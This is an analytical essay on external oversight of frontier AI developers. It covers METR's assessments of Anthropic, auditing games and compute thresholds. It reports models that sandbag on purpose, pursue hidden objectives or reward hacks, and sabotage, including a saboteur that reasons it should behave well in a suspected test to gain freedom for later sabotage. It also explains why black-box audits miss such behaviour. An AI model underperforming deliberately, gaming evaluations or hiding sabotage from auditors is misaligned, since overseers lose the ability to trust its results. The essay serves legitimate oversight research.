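The legal setting also affects how credible a developer's statement is. METR worked under confidentiality agreements that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and gave Anthropic a general veto over the Opus 4.6 review. METR says that neither company used its review to change METR's conclusions, but it has warned readers not to treat its OpenAI evaluations as robust formal oversight. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that misleads it, so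 the same statement would be more credible in a reply to the Commission than in a voluntary checklist. But fines deter lies only if the regulator might discover them, which requires access to the company's internal systems or evidence from its employees.

### Dangers missing from the list

Any list of questions reflects what its writers already worry about. The argument that nobody yet knows which training facts matter is therefore a problem for the middle position, even if overseers can trust every answer.

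METR tried to cover unknown dangers with general questions. It asked Anthropic to confirm that the company had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be, and that it knew of no special reason why test results would mislead. These questions help when the developer knows about a problem that the overseer has not thought of, but not when neither has noticed it. A developer may also honestly fail to see that some detail matters.

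The 2025 checklist also shows that a list can leave out relevant facts, since none of its ten assumptions specifically addressed whether Anthropic had used its own alignment tests to guide training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that if a developer adjusts the training until most of its tests pass, the released model is bound to pass them, so the results are much weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. For this reason, METR recommended in March 2026 that Anthropic keep some alignment tests entirely separate from training. An overseer can now add a question about the use of tests in training, but it had no direct answer for models assessed earlier.

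Follow-up questions can fill some of these gaps. In 2025, METR read Anthropic's unredacted risk report alongside the answers to its checklist and asked about several things it found. For example, it asked what Anthropic had done about a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model, and whether that had worked. A questionnaire written in advance would be unlikely to include that question, and a process limited to yes-or-no answers could easily have missed the persona. METR could ask about it only because it had seen material beyond its checklist.

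METR's more recent plans rely less on fixed statements. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to analyse incidents inside a company and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. To assess this, an investigator needs to know whether the developer rewarded clean reasoning, what it did after each incident, and whether the next model misbehaved less or merely left less evidence. The investigator is still asking for selected facts about training, but chooses them after seeing what has gone wrong.

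## Whether tests can find what training put into a model

Asking a developer about its training is worthwhile only if tests of the finished model would miss something. Researchers study how often tests miss things by running auditing games. One team trains an unwanted behaviour into a model, and a second team, the auditors, looks for it without being told what it is. The first team knows the right answer, so it can score the auditors. Nobody can do this with a real model whose faults are unknown. Researchers can also give auditors different kinds of access and see which of them succeed.

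### The hidden-objectives audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the scoring's designers didn't intend. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

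This is good evidence that black-box tests can miss something that training put into a model. It is weaker evidence about the value of training data, because the successful team also had the weights and may not have needed both. Only one team worked without either, so its failure may be partly due to skill or luck.

Anthropic later replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can play the same game many times because they don't remember the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools for reading the model's internal activity. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

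Anthropic says that the interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning. Semantic search finds passages by meaning, so an auditor can look for documents on a topic, such as how people grade AI models, without guessing the exact words. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, describes using such searches to trace suspicious behaviour to its source and to find training data that rewards deception.

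The training data therefore seems to have helped, in combination with deep access to the model. But even the pooled agents failed more often than they succeeded. Anthropic warns that it used this same game while developing the agents, which may have inflated their results, and that agents lose track of long investigations in ways people don't. A tool that helps an agent may be more or less useful to a human auditor.

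### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which makes a low score misleading. Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could tell a model that lacked an ability from one that was hiding it (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave some models harmless odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make the auditors' work harder. A blue team of three or four auditors had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

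The blue team had the models' weights from the start but never learned how the red team had made the models. In the first round, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models.

In the first round, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every honest model, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules required high figures to win.

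Being allowed to train the models helped the team. It fine-tuned a suspect model on one example of a task that a stronger model had solved correctly, then measured how much the suspect's score rose. It ran out of time before training one of the honest models. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also lowered its estimate for one honest model from 91% to 49%, which counted as correct under the rules.

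The team still got only two out of five right, partly because it ran short of time. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and the team never trained it on one. The team had rightly suspected Oak in the first round but became less suspicious in the second. When the researchers trained Oak on one of these challenges after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, three of which they tried only after the game:

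| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts of the model's work | Black-box | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompts meant to bring out better performance | Black-box | Unreliable; an honest model improved more than Cedar did |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Black-box | Unreliable |
| Deception probes (small classifiers that read internal activity) | White-box | Flagged Cedar, but harmless habits also set them off |
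| Sandbagging probes, after the game | White-box | About as useful as deception probes; would have missed Oak |
| Adding random noise to the weights, after the game | White-box | Sometimes raised scores, but not only when a model was sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into recognisable features, after the game | White-box | Some suspicious signs, but no clear proof that they would have helped |
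| Fine-tuning on an example of the same task | Permission to train | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, with some false alarms |
| Fine-tuning on an example of a different task | Permission to train | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Permission to train | Brought out no hidden ability |

The black-box methods failed on Cedar because its deliberate mistakes looked just like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Reading more transcripts wouldn't have helped much, since they contained almost no evidence of sandbagging. In an earlier practice game with two cruder sandbaggers, the blue team caught one by reading transcripts and had no false positives.

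The last row of the table matters for biological and cyber tests, where overseers often ask for a helpful-only model to get past refusals. A model that won't refuse may still underperform. Training models not to refuse may work in some cases, since earlier researchers recovered hidden abilities this way, but they often used training examples much closer to the test.

Fine-tuning on the same task also raised the scores of some honest models. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was a sandbagger. An overseer who only wants to know what a model can do can fine-tune it and use the higher score, without settling whether it was hiding anything. False alarms matter more when the overseer is trying to judge whether a model or its developer is deceptive.

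This remedy has limits. It requires a correct example, which human experts will have to write if the model under test is the most capable in existence. Open-ended work such as scientific research may have no agreed right answer to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model better at deception might perform well whenever it detected training and still underperform elsewhere.

In one of its mistakes, the blue team put the chance that an honest model was sandbagging at 95%. The model, one of the five suspects, was a copy of a small reference model that the team knew to be honest, padded to look larger without changing what it did. The team expected a model of that size to perform better. The rules forbade the team to work out where the models came from, but a truthful sentence from the developer about this model's origin would have prevented the mistake.

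### Automated auditors and the value of deeper access

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on many more models. They trained 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a slant towards one country's interests, and made the models less likely to disclose them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The scoring was generous, since the agent ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

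The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The three best tools were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write varied prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

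This counts against the idea that deeper access always finds more, although the agent did poorly partly because it used its tools badly. When it investigated a model that cheated at impossible programming problems, a white-box tool identified features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same access.

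The best black-box tools also seem to have worked partly by getting the models to reveal their training data. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would not see it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent could then work out what to test. An auditor who could search the training data might have found the same clue directly. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give their agent such a search, so their figures don't measure how much it would have helped.

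Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had planted the behaviours and trained the models not to confess. An auditor who finds nothing, like one who sees clean reasoning, therefore needs to know something about the training to judge how reassuring that is.

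Goyal and colleagues measured in more detail what an auditor gains from extra access. One of them, Sarah Cen, had co-written the 2024 defence of black-box testing. The team trained small detectors to recognise lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

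The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internals. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing. A developer might therefore be able to satisfy an auditor looking for lies by exposing a single layer, which is grey-box access.

But the detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With every layer and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to about chance on two of the models. More data often made this worse, and deeper access sometimes did too, probably because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Overseers should not expect the earlier figures to hold for new kinds of deception.

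Their other two tasks used small classifiers and produced opposite results on whether access to internals helps. Seeing a classifier's internals did little to help auditors estimate whether it treats two groups differently, which supports what Cen and Alur said about hiring software. But auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing at catching a developer who secretly substitutes the model's answer to a different question. Seeing the internals helped there because they are harder to fake consistently than a single output.

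### A saboteur that wondered whether it was in a test

Black-box methods work better when a model makes little effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then studied the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

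The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but it was easy to miss among thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result provides little evidence about models that do.

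Even so, one of the saboteur models came close to escaping detection. In a test conversation, a supposed employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, which an auditor who could see only the reply would have recorded as good behaviour.

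Models have become quite good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. This means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about nine times in ten. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. The study doesn't include later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

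These figures measure what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted, though a model could also answer dishonestly. In one part of the study, the models also mistook about half of the transcripts from real coding work for tests. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then behave well in much of its real use too.

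Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But models don't always say when they have recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), classifiers that read internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Other researchers have changed how safely a model behaved by altering the internal signals linked to this awareness, which suggests that recognition can matter even when the model doesn't mention it.

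At least one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because statements that it was being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

White-box access can partly solve this problem. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An overseer could do this without knowing anything about the data mixture or rewards. Information from the training run could also help. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. An overseer who saw only the finished model would know that it often mentioned tests, but not that it had learned to do so during training, or at which stage.

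### Planted behaviours and real ones

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour with a short round of extra training, which may make auditing look easier than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. Narrow training also leaves a small dataset that reveals the planted behaviour, while the training data of a frontier model is enormous. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

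Planting a behavior can also make auditing look harder. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models to fool auditors, as a dishonest developer might. A model that came to sandbag by accident would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and might write some of that reasoning in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. But planted sandbagging may be easier to remove by fine-tuning than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals.

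The sandbagging audit was also small. It had one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, and Taylor and colleagues say it can't support statistical guarantees. Both sandbaggers in the main game, and the models in AuditBench's main results, were based on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that was well behind the frontier by 2026. The saboteurs based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much closer to the frontier, but they were also the easiest to catch.

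### Data, fine-tuning and efficiency methods

The two best-known audits support different requests to developers, who could grant either one without the other. The hidden-objectives audit and Anthropic's later agents give an overseer some reason to ask for a search of the training data. The sandbagging audit gives a stronger reason to ask for permission to fine-tune the model.

Which one an overseer needs depends on what it suspects. If it thinks a model knows more about viruses than its score suggests, it can fine-tune the model on a correct answer and test it again. That would do little to expose a secret loyalty to a company or a government, because there is no score to raise and the overseer may not know what to look for. Training data could provide a clue. But if the model learned its bad habit through reinforcement learning, the clue would probably be in the tasks and grading rules.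 None of these experiments tested whether auditors do better when they can read those.

No auditor in any of these experiments needed a compute multiplier, and one probably wouldn't have helped those who failed. Knowing that a new method had halved the compute needed for training wouldn't have told the blue team that Cedar was performing below its ability.

The evidence about architecture is weaker. The blue team had the weights, which reveal the architecture, so its results don't show how an auditor would manage without either. None of the planted behaviours depended on an unusual design, such as one that allows neuralese. The results suggest that auditors of ordinary language models don't need a separate account of the architecture, but they leave open whether auditors of models with unusual designs would need one.

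These studies also don't compare auditors who have both the weights and training information with auditors who have only the weights. In the hidden-objectives audit, the auditors who had training data also had the weights. In the sandbagging audit, the blue team was deliberately given no information about training. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's "data", by which they meant the number of queries, though they say their method could be extended to training data and internal documents. A direct test would give two teams the same weights, permission to fine-tune and number of hours, but give only one of them the developer's account of how it trained the model.

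## Whether compute figures and test scores can show capability and its pace

Auditing games test whether an overseer can find a fault in one finished model. Overseers also have to choose which models to examine and judge how soon a more dangerous one will arrive. Laws mostly base the choice on training compute, and forecasters predict progress by extending past trends in compute and test scores. If those figures are good enough for both jobs, an overseer has one less reason to ask for the training recipe.

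### Why a FLOP figure alone misleads

A figure for training compute shows how much calculation a developer paid for, but not how well the developer used it. Researchers therefore also talk about "effective compute", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes as the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The multiplier is relative to a reference, such as the best methods of a particular year. Suppose two companies each report a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first uses the reference methods, so its effective compute is also 3 × 10²⁵. The second has found better data and a better architecture, which together give a 4x multiplier, so its effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator who saw only the reported figures would treat the two models as equals. If the second company had used half as much compute,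 it would have looked like the weaker developer but would still have had twice the effective compute of the first.

Multipliers are hard to measure. A developer can train small models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. It can then assume that the saving will be similar in a run thousands of times larger, but that isn't always true. The saving also depends on the task. Better programming data, for example, may reduce the compute a model needs to learn to write good code but not the compute it needs to learn virology. Even with the developer's own estimate, an overseer would have only a rough guide to what the model could do.

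### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

As researchers find better methods, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that this compute was falling by a factor of about 3 each year for language models.

A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the threshold in California's safety law, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years at that rate. After three years it would need 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer could then build a model with that capability without meeting either threshold, although the same capability would require enough compute to meet both today.

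A later estimate from Epoch is higher, at about 6x a year, and estimates of what researchers call catch-up progress range from 16x to 60x. The table applies each rate to the same starting point.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it drops below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 25 months |
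| 6x | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | About 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | About 7 months |

A rate of 60x probably couldn't last for three years, because the compute would fall to less than a thousandth of what AI21 Labs reported for a training run in 2024. The last column is more useful because it assumes the trend holds for only months.

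The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The 3x figure is based on how well models predict text, which mostly reflects improvements in pretraining. The 6x figure is based on benchmark scores, so it also reflects reinforcement learning and other later training, which can make a model much better at answering questions without making it much better at predicting text.

Catch-up progress is how much less compute a later developer needs to match a capability that another developer has already reached. The follower knows the capability is possible, can copy public methods, and can train on text from a stronger model. The follower's total doesn't include the compute used to build that stronger model. A follower may also tune its model to the benchmarks used for the comparison, which would make the reduction in compute look larger than it is.

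An overseer that wants to judge when a leading developer will first build a model that can help make a biological weapon needs to know how fast methods improve at the frontier. If it also wants to judge how long it will be before dozens of companies can do the same, it needs the catch-up rate.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Even when two models come from the same company, the one trained with more compute can be less capable. Epoch found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extensive reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from scaling up pretraining again. Epoch did not expect the fall in compute to continue into the next generation, so this was an exception to the trend. But a regulator who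 had only compute figures would have needed to test the models to discover that GPT-5 was more capable.

Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training compute, and a FLOP used for it affects a model's capabilities differently from a FLOP used for pretraining. How much a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the tasks and the grading. Two developers could each report 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and end up with models that are good at quite different things, because one used nearly all of it for pretraining and the other used half for reinforcement learning. The total doesn't show that difference, but a developer could report the split without describing its tasks.

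A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. Both use inference compute, the computation used to run a model, which training compute figures don't include. Test scores reflect only as much inference compute as the evaluator pays for. If an evaluator spends $10 on each task, the scores may be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with $10,000. An overseer therefore needs to know both the model's scores and how much inference compute the developer used to get its own best results.

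### Choosing which models to examine

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, since they want the threshold only to select models for testing. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, has trouble hiding the cost of a very large run, and reveals little by reporting it. If the threshold selects a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork and testing.

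Leaving out a dangerous model is the more serious mistake, because then nobody has to test it. How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus is dangerous however many better models exist, so a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall as methods improve, and would apply to more developers every year. Other dangers arise when a model is the first to have a capability, such as enabling a new kind of cyberattack that nobody may have prepared a defence against. A threshold meant to catch that model could rise along with the frontier, so one fixed threshold can't cover both kinds of danger.

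Regulators can correct for outdated compute thresholds without learning developers' training methods. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below its compute threshold if the model's capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, and the register that McKernon and colleagues proposed would use a much lower threshold for models that specialise in biology or cyberattacks. A regulator could also require developers to notify it when a model matches the test scores of one that has already caused concern. Outdated thresholds are therefore a good reason to add capability tests, but a fairly weak reason to collect multipliers. The case for collecting them would be much stronger if a law set its threshold in effective compute, because the regulator would then have to check each company's estimate of its own multiplier.

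All these corrections are easier if the regulator knows how fast capability is improving. Faster improvement would shorten every period in the last column of the table, at least for developers with the new methods.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on what it takes to measure that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI for research and development (R&D), and whether anything would soon slow it down. METR fears that extreme capabilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly accelerate their own development.

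METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's own summary of what it saw, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount spent on running them
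- past figures for the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas of the work
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much faster staff thought AI made them, the amount of code they produced and the company's spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with important staff, which left out the most sensitive topics

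Anthropic declined a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR was examining a research programme and had to rely on Anthropic's own test scores.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

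The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating from the results how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

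Test scores showed the speed-up, but the most informative scores weren't public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Including them made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that one exceptional model had appeared and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

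The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When a model goes from 90% to 95% on a benchmark, its capability may have improved a little or a lot, depending on how much harder the last questions are. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This problem gets worse as models approach full marks, as Anthropic's increasingly do.

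METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and they are consistent with a speed-up anywhere from slight to dramatic.

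### What caused the speed-up

METR said it was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute was not the cause. It could say so because it had the company's figures for training compute in each area. A regulator given the same figures confidentially could probably make the same check without knowing anything about the methods.

The cause of the speed-up was harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI had caused. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried many more.

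In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run.

But Cotra, who did not take part in METR's project or see the unredacted report, argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Her argument starts from effective compute. Suppose, for example, that training compute used to triple each year and better methods gave another 3x, so that effective compute grew 9x a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute raises scores by the same amount, then doubling the pace of score gains means fitting two years' growth in effective compute into one, or 9 × 9 = 81x. Training compute is still only tripling, so better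 methods have to supply the other 27x, which would previously have taken three years.

The answer depends on the starting figures. If methods had been giving 4x a year and compute only 2x, doubling the pace would take two and a half years' worth of improvement in methods each year. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because she is uncertain how much of the speed-up AI caused.

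She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, so progress in methods depends on the square root of each. With no extra compute for experiments, finding improvements two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the estimate to roughly ten times, close to what staff had reported.

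The match is interesting but doesn't prove much, because the polls are weak evidence and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Cotra assumes an exponent of 0.5 for labour. Making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would require a labour speed-up of under 4x if labour mattered more and the exponent were 0.7, but over 20x if the exponent were 0.3. A company can estimate such figures from its records of who worked on which advance and how much compute the experiments used, while outsiders mostly have to guess.

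### Predicting what comes next

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that would stop capability from improving over the next 12 months. It therefore saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. However, it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

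That admission is some of the strongest evidence for giving overseers deep access. METR would apparently have reached a different view of the future if it had seen only a general account of Anthropic's research. The admission also suggests that deep access has limits, since METR had nearly everything it had asked for and still did not trust its forecast.

The estimate of the current pace could also be wrong in either direction. METR said the true acceleration might be higher because some growth rates had risen again recently, AI might soon take over more research tasks, and the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact. It might be lower because factors other than AI explain more of the progress than METR thought, because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. More evidence from inside the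 company would make most of these possibilities easier to judge.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

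METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Set against the questions METR was trying to answer, the redactions fall roughly like this:

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
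|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | About twice the earlier rate, supported by the benchmark index | Key intermediate measures and other evidence of the speed-up |
| What is the cause? | Faster growth in training compute is not; AI is probably most of it | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and the reasons for crediting AI |
| Will the speed-up continue? | No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months, with low confidence | Details of the possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
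| How much did METR see? | A short list of the kinds of data | The detailed description of the data |

Anthropic left METR's main conclusions in place. Readers can therefore see METR's opinion on every row, but they can check it against much evidence only for the first. The public evidence for that row is consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to a tripling.

According to METR, Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for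 others to go faster", which would add to the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

METR replied that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, given how important the questions were. It said the report did not achieve transparency about evidence. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together, so other experts who saw it might well have reached different conclusions.

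Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a heavily redacted report to none. He supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Brinsa was harsher, objecting that Anthropic controlled the evidence even though METR controlled its own conclusions.

McCandlish's argument against publication is reasonable if rivals could use the information. But it doesn't apply to showing the report to a government that can keep it secret, and Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR. A subpoena or a regulator's confidential request would let officials with no stake in the company check METR's reasoning. Readers also can't tell how many of the redactions protect the public rather than Anthropic's lead. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was planning to sell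 shares to the public later that month, which gave it an unusual amount to protect.

The arrangement was also voluntary. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, and that one of its team members had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

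A separate arrangement announced in October gives six METR employees access to Anthropic's systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact a few kinds of information, including customer data and certain details of model architecture.

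McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks" of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy. The analysis would help outsiders most if it disclosed some of the measures missing from METR's report, even if only as ranges.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the dangers of automating AI research. The public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

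The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

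METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. The private evidence therefore did not change the conclusion about current risk, but it cast doubt on Anthropic's account of how close it was to the threshold.

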